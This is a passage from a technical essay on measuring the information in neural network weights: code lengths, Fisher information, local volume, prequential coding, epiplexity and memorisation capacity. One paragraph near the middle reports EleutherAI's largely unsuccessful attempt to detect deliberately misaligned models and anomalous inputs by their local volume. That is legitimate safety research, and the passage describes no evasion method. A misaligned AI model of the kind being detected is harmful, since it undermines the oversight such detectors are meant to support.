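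$P$ and $Q$ resemble a Bayesian prior and posterior, but the code length is valid even if $P$ would be absurd as a belief about the world. Similarly, we can choose a Gaussian $Q$ without assuming that repeated training runs would produce weights with a Gaussian distribution. $Q$ describes the weights we have, and its random variation expresses how precisely we describe them. With $\beta=1$ and no restriction on the shape of $Q$, the best $Q$ is the Bayesian posterior for that prior and loss.

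Shannon's measure is one special case. Averaged over datasets, the cost of the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}_D\,D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=I(W;D)+D_{KL}(\bar Q\,\|\,P)$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average of $Q$ over all possible datasets. The second term is never negative, so the cheapest $P$ is $\bar Q$ itself, and the cost is then exactly $I(W;D)$. In the example with two labels, this $P$ gives the weights 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average cost is 1.5 bits. If we had given each weight a probability of 1/3, the cost would have been 1.58 bits. So any fixed $P$ gives, on average, at least Shannon's value.

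### How many bits does one weight need?

Take a network with a single weight, which training has set to 0.5. Let $P$ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and $Q$ a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance $s^2$. Near 0.5, the total loss rises as $\tfrac h2(w-0.5)^2$, where $h$ is its curvature. Leaving out the constant part of the loss, we have to minimise

$$\frac{h s^2}{2}+\frac{\beta}{2}\left(s^2+0.25-1-\ln s^2\right)$$

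The first term is the extra loss from describing the weight imprecisely, and the second is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The best variance is

$$s^2=\frac{\beta}{h+\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ and $h=99$, this gives $s^2=0.01$. The weight needs a precision of about 0.1, and the KL divergence is 1.93 nats, or about 2.8 bits. With $h=3$, $s^2$ is 0.25, a precision of about 0.5 is enough, and the weight holds about 0.6 bits. In both cases the trained value is 0.5, and a computer may store it in 32 bits. The difference in information comes from how much the loss rises when we change the weight slightly.

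The result also depends on what the receiver knew in advance:

| $P$ | Bits when $h=99$ | Bits when $h=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the receiver expects a much wider range of weights, so locating the weight in it takes about 3 more bits. Each further doubling of the standard deviation adds about 1 bit, without limit. In the third row, $P$ already describes the weight almost as precisely as the task requires. The value also depends on $\beta$. For $h=99$ and the first $P$, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 lowers the value from 2.8 bits to 1.2.

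### The bound on test loss, and the objection that the code is arbitrary

If anyone can change the number of bits by choosing another $P$, it may seem pointless to call it the information in the weights. Achille, Paolini and Soatto accept that the choice is arbitrary, and reply that this flexibility is useful because different codes connect the training data to different properties of the network. One connection is a bound on the loss on new data. For a loss between 0 and 1, $N$ training examples and any $\beta$ above 1/2, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

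$$L_{\text{test}}(Q)\le\frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\beta}}\left[L_{\text{train}}(Q)+\frac{\beta}{N}\left(D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac1\delta\right)\right]$$

Both losses are now averages per example. Suppose the training loss is 0.05, there are 50,000 examples, and the weights hold 2,000 nats. With $\beta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the test loss is at most 0.18. If the weights hold 50,000 nats, the limit is 2.1, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

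This bound is valid for every $P$ that doesn't depend on the training data, though a poor choice of $P$ makes it weak. The third row of the table would violate this requirement if somebody had looked at the trained weight before centring $P$ on 0.5. The bound applies directly to networks with weights drawn from $Q$, and only indirectly to the single network at the centre of $Q$.

I think this is a good reply as far as bounds are concerned, but it doesn't give the number of bits an absolute meaning. 

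Achille, Paolini and Soatto show how large the difference can be, using a model small enough for them to calculate the Shannon value. It had one parameter and estimated the mean of 100 numbers. The Shannon information was about 4 nats, while the best Gaussian $P$ gave between 4,000 and 5,000. Both values fell when they trained with smaller batches. Different codes may therefore show the same trend even when their values differ greatly, though this is evidence from a single toy model.

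### From curvature to Fisher information

With many weights and Gaussian choices of $P$ and $Q$, the part of the code length that depends on curvature is mainly

$$\frac12\sum_i\ln\left(1+\frac{\lambda^2h_i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of $P$ and the $h_i$ are the curvatures of the loss along its main directions in weight space. When a curvature is already large, making it four times larger adds about 1 bit.

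If the network predicts nearly all its training examples correctly, these curvatures are close to those of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big[\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)\,\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)^{T}\big]$$

This matrix measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. A small change $\delta$ in the weights moves the outputs by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^TF\delta$. The labels $y$ come from the network's own predictions, so the calculation doesn't need the true labels. Despite its name, Fisher information is not measured in bits, and it contributes to a code length only through the logarithm above.

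The full matrix has as many rows and columns as the network has weights, so researchers often calculate only its trace, the sum of the curvatures. The same trace can correspond to different code lengths. For example, with $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=1$, two weights at zero with a trace of 102 hold 2.6 bits if their curvatures are 102 and 0, but 4.3 bits if both are 51.

The curvature of the loss can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that we can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's by the same number without changing the network's outputs, for example when the units are ReLUs. With a factor of 10, the curvatures become 100 times smaller in the first layer and 100 times larger in the second.

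### What this implies for activations

Noise in the weights also gives a way to decide which differences between activations matter. Achille, Paolini and Soatto perturb the weights as much as the best code allows, and ask how much information about the input remains in the activations:

$$I_{\text{eff}}(X;T)=I\big(X;f_{w+\epsilon}(X)\big),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\beta F^{-1})$$

They call this the effective information. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by the weight from the earlier example. With $h=99$, the weight is $0.5\pm0.1$, so an input of 1 gives an activation of $0.5\pm0.1$ and an input of 3 gives $1.5\pm0.3$. An observer can usually tell these activations apart. With $h=3$, they are $0.5\pm0.5$ and $1.5\pm1.5$, and the observer often can't.

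In a real network, then, lower Fisher information in the weights means lower effective information in the activations. The derivation uses approximations that need a small $\beta$, so it supports a tendency more than an exact value. The size of this noise depends on how much the network's predictions can tolerate, unlike an experimenter's bins or fixed-size noise on the activations. The details it blurs may still be present in the exact activations. A decoder might even reconstruct the picture from those activations, although the network's answer doesn't depend on the blurred details.

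### An early rise and a later fall

In children and young animals, a temporary vision problem during a critical period can cause permanent damage. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found a similar effect in image classifiers and used Fisher information to investigate it. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a chosen number of epochs, they switched to the sharp photographs and trained for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and it made up to three times as many errors as a normal one.

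They then blurred the photographs for 40 epochs, starting at different times. The damage was greatest around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and late blurring did little or no harm. Turning the photographs upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less harm than blurring them, perhaps because the network learns to classify without fine detail from blurred photographs but learns nothing about photographs from noise.

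In a normally trained network, the trace of the Fisher information rose sharply at first. It began to fall when test accuracy levelled off, though accuracy still improved slightly as the trace fell. The network's sensitivity to blur followed almost the same curve. When the researchers blurred the photographs early in training, the trace rose further and stayed higher even after they removed the blur.

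The trace for individual layers may explain why recovery was difficult. The middle layers had the highest values when the network trained without blur. When the photographs were blurred until epoch 100, the later layers had the highest values, and the middle layers' values stayed low even after the photographs became sharp. Removing the blur earlier partly shifted the balance back toward the middle layers.

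Achille and colleagues describe the two phases as memorisation followed by forgetting, but "forgetting" is an interpretation of the measured fall in Fisher information. For example, if a classifier with one weight, two classes and an input of 1 gives one class a probability $p$, its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at $p=0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. So Fisher information can fall ninefold just because the classifier has become more confident. The weight then needs less precision, which does shorten the code, but we can't infer that the weight has lost any particular fact about the training data.

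The researchers saw the same general trend with an approximation to the log-determinant, which is closer to a code length than the trace is. But in a small three-layer network trained on a simpler task, Achille, Paolini and Soatto found that the log-determinant grew as the boundary between the classes became more complicated, with small bumps when the network learned new features. So a late fall may not occur in every network.

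The two phases resemble those that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported for activations. But Achille and colleagues found no clear trend in the size or variation of the gradients, so their results don't support the drift-and-diffusion explanation. They also found that the early phase mostly determined the final accuracy, and they suggest that low curvature at the end may be a side effect of good training rather than the cause of good generalisation.

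### The chance of guessing a trained network

We can also measure a network's information by the probability that weights drawn at random would give the same behaviour. If the probability is 1 in 8, it takes 3 bits to pick out such a network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed this approach in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, and they call this probability the network's local volume. The measure fits the earlier definition. If $P$ is the distribution of the starting weights, and $Q$ is $P$ restricted to networks that behave like the trained one, then $D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the logarithm of one over the local volume.

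They estimate it as follows:

1. Run the trained network on a set of inputs and record its output probabilities.
2. Choose a random direction in weight space and move the weights along it until the outputs differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats.
3. Repeat this for many directions, usually 100.
4. Calculate the probability of the region inside these distances under the distribution of the starting weights.

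For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated chance was 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 1.2 billion bits (39 bits per weight). We could write out all the weights at ordinary 32-bit precision in about 1.0 billion bits, so the estimate exceeds the length of their shortest description.

Part of the excess may come from the estimator, which tends to underestimate the region's size. In a space with millions of dimensions, the region can extend very far in some directions and hardly at all in others, and random directions rarely line up with the long ones. Suppose a region extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. A typical random direction reaches the edge after about 1.4 units, but a ball with the same volume would have a radius of 10. Using 1.4 instead of 10 adds about 2.8 bits per weight to the estimated information.

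Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser already records. Since the estimator is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, they treat larger estimates as more accurate. But they don't know how close their best estimates are to the true volume.

Measured this way, the information in Pythia 31M rose throughout training, quickly at first and then more smoothly. In the image classifiers, by contrast, the Fisher trace rose and then fell. These results don't contradict each other, because the networks, tasks and measures all differ, but they do show that weights don't always lose information in the later part of training.

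### Overfitted networks and larger datasets

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which they trained to fit the same CIFAR-10 images while doing badly on a separate set, so it generalised worse. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume and thus held less information, apparently because the extra objective slowed its learning. At around 30,000 steps its volume fell below the normal network's, at about the time the losses on the validation images and on the separate set moved far apart. The difference in volume also appeared on training images that both networks classified well, so an overfitted network can need a longer description even where its answers look normal.

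We can't conclude that more information always means worse generalisation. Fan and colleagues measured the region around a trained network in which the training loss stays low. Like Scherlis and Belrose, they found smaller regions for poisoned networks. But networks trained on more correctly labelled data also had smaller regions, and these networks generalised better. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this was true even when they measured every network's region using the loss on the same small dataset.

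The bound on test loss explains both findings, because it divides the information by the number of examples. If a network takes up 10 times as much information from 100 times as much data, it takes up a tenth as much per example. A poisoned network takes up more information without having more useful examples to learn from.

Scherlis and Belrose connect their results to the volume hypothesis, the idea that networks generalise well mainly because good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested a related version in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using small networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1. They estimated how many settings of the weights fit all the training images, and how accurate most of those settings were on new images. Networks trained with gradients did better than typical random solutions, but their advantage generally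 shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. The training algorithm therefore matters a good deal when there is very little data, and volume alone can't explain which network it finds.

Local volume has been less useful for finding unusual behaviour. EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, tested it on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. When the group added noise to the weights, these models changed slightly less on average than normal ones, although it had expected them to change more. In a second test, it tried to detect anomalous inputs by their small local volumes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.38 and the best method based on activations scored 0.76. EleutherAI has no current plans to continue this research and now measures how a model's behaviour changes when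 its training data change.

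## How many bits does a network absorb, judged from its loss curve?

We can send someone a trained network by sending its weights, or by sending the labels of its training examples and letting the receiver repeat the training. The second way doesn't require a code for the weights, so we don't have to choose a distribution over them. The length of the message is also easy to measure, because it is a sum of losses that researchers usually record anyway. But the labels contain noise as well as whatever the network learned from them, so we have to decide how many of the bits to count as information the network absorbed.

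### Sending a network by sending its labels

The sender and the receiver start with the same architecture, initial weights, training algorithm and inputs. Only the sender has the labels. They then proceed as follows:

1. Both run their copy of the network on the next input and get the same probability for every possible label.
2. The sender encodes the true label using these probabilities.
3. The receiver decodes the label.
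4. Both take the same training step on this example, so their copies stay identical.

This is the prequential code. For $n$ examples its length is

$$L_{\text{preq}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{i-1}(y_i|x_i)}$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the network after it has trained on the first $i-1$ examples. Each term is the ordinary loss on an example that the network has not yet trained on. With batches, the sender encodes a whole batch before both copies update. In a language model, the next token takes the place of the label.

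At the end the receiver has the labels and also the trained network. If the receiver had owned the final network $p_n$ from the start, the labels alone would have taken fewer bits. We credit the difference to the network:

$$\text{credit}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p_{i-1}(y_i|x_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{p_n(y_i|x_i)}\right)$$

On a plot of the loss, the credit is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. For example, suppose the loss on five successive blocks of 1,000 tokens is 8, 5, 4, 3.5 and 3.2 bits per token, and the final loss is 3. Encoding all five blocks during training takes 23,700 bits. Encoding them with the final network would take 15,000, so the credit is 8,700 bits, of which 5,000 come from the first block. If training continues at a loss of 3, each further block lengthens the code by 3,000 bits without changing the credit.

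The credit also depends on how fast the network learns. If a smaller step size means the network needs twice as many tokens to pass through the same losses, the credit doubles to 17,400 bits, although the final loss is the same. So the credit measures how many bits it took to teach this network by this procedure, and a better procedure could lower it.

### Coin flips that the network memorises

Suppose that the labels are $n$ fair coin flips. As long as the network gives heads and tails equal probability, each new label takes 1 bit to encode, so the code is $n$ bits long. The network then trains on the same examples repeatedly until it has memorised every label.

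If we measure the final loss on the training data, it is zero, and we credit the network with $n$ bits. If we measure it on new data, where the memorised labels don't help, it is still 1 bit per label, and we credit the network with zero bits. Both numbers are correct, since the first measures how much the weights store about the $n$ coin flips and the second measures how much of that helps predict anything else. Which data we use matters much less when a network sees every example only once, because it has little opportunity to memorise particular examples.

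*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the training data and calls the credit the prequential regret. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses new data and calls it the excess description length.

The credit for new data is zero only if memorising does not make the network overconfident. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to one side of every new coin, its average loss on new data is 1.74 bits, and the credit becomes $-0.74n$. Donoway and colleagues allow negative values and interpret them as a sign that training has made the network's predictions worse.

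In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used a prequential code to compress the 60,000 training labels of MNIST. To keep the computation manageable, one can retrain the network only at chosen points in the sequence. The labels take about 199,000 bits if all ten digits are equally likely. With their best network, which classified 99.5% of the test images correctly, they took 4,100 bits, or 2.1% of that. A network with far more weights than training labels can therefore still compress those labels, provided that nobody has to send the weights. According to Yang and colleagues, Blier and Ollivier argued that the code contains a description of the network, but left open how long that description is.

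### Structure that a limited observer can find

Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues make the split between noise and structure part of a definition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider all programs $P$ that can sample data and calculate probabilities for it within a time limit $T$. Out of these they choose the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and $X$ is a whole dataset. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. A million coin flips have a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other. A strictly alternating sequence of zeros and ones has little of either. Epiplexity is high when a long program saves even more bits on the data than it costs.

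The time limit is needed because some data look random only to an observer who can't compute for long enough. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines all of it. But if the generator is secure, no observer with a realistic time limit can predict the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, it has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. So a deterministic computation can create information for a limited observer, even though it can't increase Shannon entropy.

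There is also a proof that data with high epiplexity exist, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the guaranteed amount grows only with the logarithm of the length of the data, and the proof doesn't produce an example. The claim that text or images contain a lot of epiplexity is therefore based on estimates.

### Two ways to estimate it

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks of different sizes, trained for different lengths of time. They count the operations needed to train each network and run it on the dataset, and look for the shortest total code within a computing budget. Epiplexity therefore depends on both the dataset and the budget. When we watch one network learn, the architecture is fixed, so we get only the estimate for that network.

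The simpler estimator is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. It isn't a true code length, for two reasons. First, it subtracts the length of the code for the data given the final network from the length of the total code. Both are upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, but the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit on anything. Second, the argument shows only that a program of roughly this length exists, and that program might exceed the time limit.

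The second estimator, requential coding, avoids both problems by sending artificial data. If the receiver only needs to end up with a good network, the sender doesn't have to specify the real tokens, because other tokens with the same statistics will do. The sender uses copies of an ordinary network, saved during its training, as teachers. At each step both sides train a student on a token drawn at random from the current teacher's predictions. Sending this token takes about

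$$D_{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})$$

bits, plus a small overhead. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives each 0.5. The cost is 0.53 bits, whereas an ordinary code built on the student's predictions would need 1 bit. If the student already agrees with the teacher, the cost is zero apart from the overhead, however random the tokens are, so the sender does not pay for noise. The overhead is a few bits per training step, which is negligible when each step covers a large batch.

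Finzi and colleagues found that the area under the loss curve was typically several times larger than the requential estimate. The two usually rank datasets similarly, especially within groups of similar datasets, but this isn't guaranteed. Requential coding takes two to ten times as long as ordinary training. The loss curve is therefore good enough for a rough ranking of datasets, but its value in bits may be several times too high. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method naturally gives a low-compute, per-batch signal that a network could train on directly.

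### What the epiplexity experiments found

Cellular automata show how entropy and epiplexity can differ. In these experiments, an automaton was a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depended on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from a random start:

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
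|---|---|---|
| 15, which is periodic | Low | Low |
| 30, which looks random | High | Low |
| 54, which forms moving patterns | Medium | High |

The programs that generate the three datasets are almost identical, so the differences come from what a limited observer can learn from their output. For rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models found more regularities.

More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. In another test with rule 54, models that predicted the final row without working through the intermediate rows absorbed more structure as the compute budget grew. Above a certain budget, a model that did work through the intermediate rows gave a much shorter code, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. That model had probably learned to simulate the rule, which takes only a short program. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare in natural data at realistic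 budgets.

A model can also learn skills that the process behind the data never used. In another experiment, a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols generated each sequence, and the models saw the table with some columns missing. They had to use the visible columns and infer the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when the table was partly hidden than when it was fully visible or fully hidden, cases that each required only one of these skills.

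Entropy and epiplexity also depended on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is hard, and both measures were higher when the board came first. After further training, both sets of models were equally good at chess puzzles, but those trained with the board first were better at judging which side was ahead.

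Among the natural datasets, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. The images had the most total information, but more than 99% of it was random detail at a budget that allowed models of up to 160 million weights.

For larger budgets, they relied on published scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls with more weights and more data. Suppose that after $s$ tokens the loss is still $(s/D_0)^{-\beta}$ above its lowest possible value, where $D_0$ and $\beta$ are constants for the dataset. After $D$ tokens the area above the final loss is

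$$\int_0^D\left[\left(\frac{s}{D_0}\right)^{-\beta}-\left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{-\beta}\right]ds=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{1-\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.3$, doubling the data multiplies the estimated number of bits absorbed by about 1.6, so the network absorbs less from each new token, but the total keeps growing. The same formula gives the epiplexity of a dataset when computing power is no longer the limit. For a trillion tokens and the computing power used to train Llama 3 70B, a large language model from 2024, the estimated epiplexity is again highest for text and lowest for images.

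Finzi and colleagues hope that epiplexity can show which data prepare a model for new tasks. As further evidence, they cite a method that selects training data whose loss is falling quickly. This method raised estimated epiplexity and improved results on other tasks. Only the improved results are informative, because selecting for a fast-falling loss almost directly selects for a large area under the curve, and so for high estimated epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues also stress that the structure a model absorbs may be irrelevant to a particular task, as it seems to have been for the chess puzzles.

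### Which regularities come first

A two-part code also predicts which features a network will use. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, assume that training finds the model $p$ with the lowest expected cost on $N$ examples:

$$L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{KL}\big(p^*(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x)\big)$$

$L(p)$ is the length of the model's description, and $p^*$ is the true distribution of the labels. We pay the first cost once, and the second again for every example. Suppose we could classify birds from the background alone, from their anatomy, or from every clue in the picture, including signs of where somebody took it. With made-up costs, the totals in bits might be:

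| Model | Description | Waste per label | $N=1{,}000$ | $N=10{,}000$ | $N=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.2 | 300 | 2,100 | 20,100 |
| Anatomy | 600 | 0.05 | 650 | 1,100 | 5,600 |
| Every clue | 2,600 | 0 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,600 |

Relying on the background takes the fewest bits up to about 3,300 pictures, relying on anatomy takes the fewest from there to 40,000, and using every clue takes the fewest after that. Only anatomy still works when waterbirds appear on land or the pictures come from a new place. So more data can first make a network more reliable in unfamiliar conditions and later make it less reliable.

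To test this, Marty and colleagues made a version of MNIST in which a digit's shape determined its label, apart from some noise. Colour gave a simple but unreliable clue, and watermarks specific to each image's source gave a complicated one. They could make the watermarks harder to learn by adding more patterns. They used prequential coding to estimate the code length of each candidate model, and report that the networks switched features in the same order as the ideal compressor would.

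This supports the theory in a setting designed to have clear alternatives. The theory orders features by how many examples it takes to make them worth learning, so it doesn't directly predict what a network learns at step 100 or step 10,000 of one run. If every example is new, the number of examples grows with the number of steps, and the network may well learn features in a similar order during the run.

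### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. Donoway and colleagues want to know whether it brings out a skill that the model already had or gives it a new one, since the two can produce the same improvement in accuracy. A skill that is already present may need very little data to bring out, so people with few resources could do it. They measure

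$$\text{EDL}=L_{\text{preq}}-n\,L_{\text{new}}$$

where EDL is the excess description length, and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the final model's average loss on new data. They prove that its expected value is never negative if no training step makes the expected loss on new data worse. An older quantity, the surplus description length, subtracts the best loss that any model of the same kind could reach, which is usually unknown.

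For example, suppose a model can already add and multiply, and an unfamiliar symbol means one or the other. The first answer costs 1 bit and settles the matter, so the EDL is 1 bit. Now suppose the symbol instead assigns arbitrary yes-or-no answers to 100 inputs, and examples arrive at random. The model has to see every input once, which takes 519 examples on average, and the EDL approaches 100 bits. Both models end up answering perfectly. The EDL divided by the number of examples behaves differently on the way:

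| Examples so far | Eliciting (bits per example) | Teaching (bits per example) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The value falls from the start if the model already has the skill, but rises at first if the model must learn many separate facts. This is because each new fact improves the final model, which increases the credit given to all the earlier examples. Donoway and colleagues use this initial rise as a sign of teaching.

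Three of their other toy models show what can complicate the picture:

- **Rare cases.** A rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of inputs improves the average by only 0.02 bits per example. A model can therefore gain an important but rarely used skill with hardly any change in EDL.
- **Format.** A model may quickly learn to begin each reply with "The answer is", and only later learn the answers. The EDL per example can then fall before it rises. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.
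- **One decisive label.** Suppose eight rules are equally likely, and for some input only one of them predicts "yes". If the label is "yes", it costs 3 bits and removes all 3 bits of uncertainty about the rule, although it is only a yes-or-no label.

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. Donoway and colleagues therefore overstate the last example when they write that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be as large as the uncertainty about the rule, even when the label has little entropy. In the example, "yes" appears only one time in eight, and the label gives 0.54 bits about the rule on average.

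They report that experiments support the distinction, and they give the full details in a companion paper. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion weights, EDL per token fell steadily for elicited skills but rose at first for taught ones. It was near zero for randomly shuffled labels. They also fine-tuned models through adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for elicited skills, and above 1 bit for taught ones. Teaching a model multiplication beforehand lowered this threshold for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100.

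That last result is the most convincing, because the researchers controlled whether the skill was present. I'd be more careful about diagnosing an unknown model from its curve. The EDL depends on the training algorithm, so a learning rate that starts very low could delay the improvement and produce an initial rise even for a skill the model already had.

### Does the regret limit the information in the weights?

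Yang and colleagues try to make precise the older idea that a prequential code contains a description of the network. Their regret is $R=L_{\text{preq}}-\hat L$, where $\hat L$ is the final network's total loss on all its training labels. Writing $Y$ for these labels and $X$ for the inputs, they state that

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\;\ge\;I(W;Y|X)+\mathbb{E}_X\,D_{KL}\big(p(Y|X)\,\|\,p_{\text{preq}}(Y|X)\big)$$

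The first term on the right is the information that the weights hold about the labels, and the second is the average number of bits that the prequential code wastes. If training is deterministic, the first term is the entropy of the weights given the inputs.

The theorem assumes that the network gives its training labels at least the probability that an observer would give them after seeing only the inputs and the final weights:

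$$p_W(Y|X)\ge p(Y|X,W)$$

Yang and colleagues expect this condition to hold when a network fits its labels well and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. But for given inputs and weights, both sides of the condition are probability distributions over the same sets of labels, so each sums to 1. If one side is larger for some sets of labels, it must be smaller for others, so the condition can hold for every set only if the two sides are equal.

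The inequality can fail when they aren't equal. In the earlier case of two coin-flip labels, training sets a single weight to the number of ones, and the weight holds 1.5 bits about the labels. Sending both labels with the untrained network takes 2 bits. Suppose the trained network predicts a one with probability 0, 1/2 or 1 when its weight is 0, 1 or 2. Sending the labels then takes 0 bits when they agree and 2 bits when they differ, so it takes 1 bit on average. The expected regret is $2-1=1$ bit, less than the 1.5 bits in the weight.

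We can get a weaker result without the condition. No code for the labels can be shorter on average than their entropy, and the weights can't hold more information about the labels than that entropy, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\;\ge\;H(Y|X)-\mathbb{E}[\hat L]\;\ge\;I(W;Y|X)-\mathbb{E}[\hat L]$$

If a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, $\hat L$ is small, and the regret is close to a true upper limit on how much information the weights hold about the labels. If the network fits them badly, the regret may be far too low to serve as an upper limit.

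### Does the regret predict generalisation?

Yang and colleagues also use the regret to derive a limit on the number of test errors. For deterministic training, the code in their proof has to specify which examples were in the training set, which takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. With these bits included, the limit allows every test image to be misclassified, however small the regret. It excludes a number of errors only if a random split of the images would produce that number with a probability below a threshold, and the threshold is lower than one over the number of possible splits. Any number of errors that a random split can produce has a probability of at least one over the number of splits, so the limit excludes none of them.

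Their experiments are more useful. They divided the training data into up to 40 growing blocks, trained on each successive portion, and measured the loss on the next block. On CIFAR-10 they ran 540 training configurations and kept those with a training accuracy above 85%. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of the information that the weights hold about the training set. The regret also tracked the gap closely in 99 runs on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Three networks that fitted their data very badly had a negative regret, which can't be a description length.

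But this correlation comes partly from how the regret and the gap are defined. Each block works as a small test set before the network trains on it. Half of the images are scored by networks that have trained on at least half of the data, and these scores should be close to the final test loss. The regret and the gap also both subtract the final training loss. So the regret may predict generalisation well because it contains many small tests of generalisation, and the experiments don't establish whether a short description of the weights is the cause. A practical advantage of the regret is that it needs no separate test set, though retraining on each portion of the data takes a lot of computing.

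### How much can a model memorise?

The coin-flip experiment becomes a test of capacity if we keep adding random labels until the network can't memorise any more. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained on uniformly random data, which contain nothing to generalise from, so any reduction in the code length of the training data must come from memorisation. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-type models. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion weights could memorise about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes.

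Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised until their capacity was full, then began to generalise and memorised less about individual texts. So with the same architecture, the loss can keep falling while the amount of memorised detail goes down. A total for "absorbed bits" that doesn't separate new data from training data would mix up these two changes.

Other experiments give different capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits per weight with an earlier estimate of about 2, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and found 0.78 bits per weight. The amount of memorised data still grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so that relation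 seems well supported, but the figure of 3.6 doesn't hold for all networks.

The measured value also depends on what counts as memorised. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small adapters on random sequences with a true entropy of 704 bits each. With the largest dataset, training an adapter for a model of 500 million weights reduced the code length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, because the adapter had learned what the random tokens look like in general. The measure counts only bits saved below 704, and no training sequence's code length fell below that, so the measured memory was zero. An adapter for a larger model reached 2 bits per trainable weight, which may still be below its capacity.

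These capacities are far smaller than the 39 bits per weight that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for reproducing a small language model's behaviour, partly because capacity includes only the details of the training data that reduce the number of bits needed to encode those data.

### Equal totals, different contents

The loss depends on the network's output, so its curve doesn't show how much information each layer absorbed. In the example with five blocks, the 8,700 bits could reflect changes in one layer or in all of them. Donoway and colleagues list as an open question how absorbed information is distributed across a model's parts.

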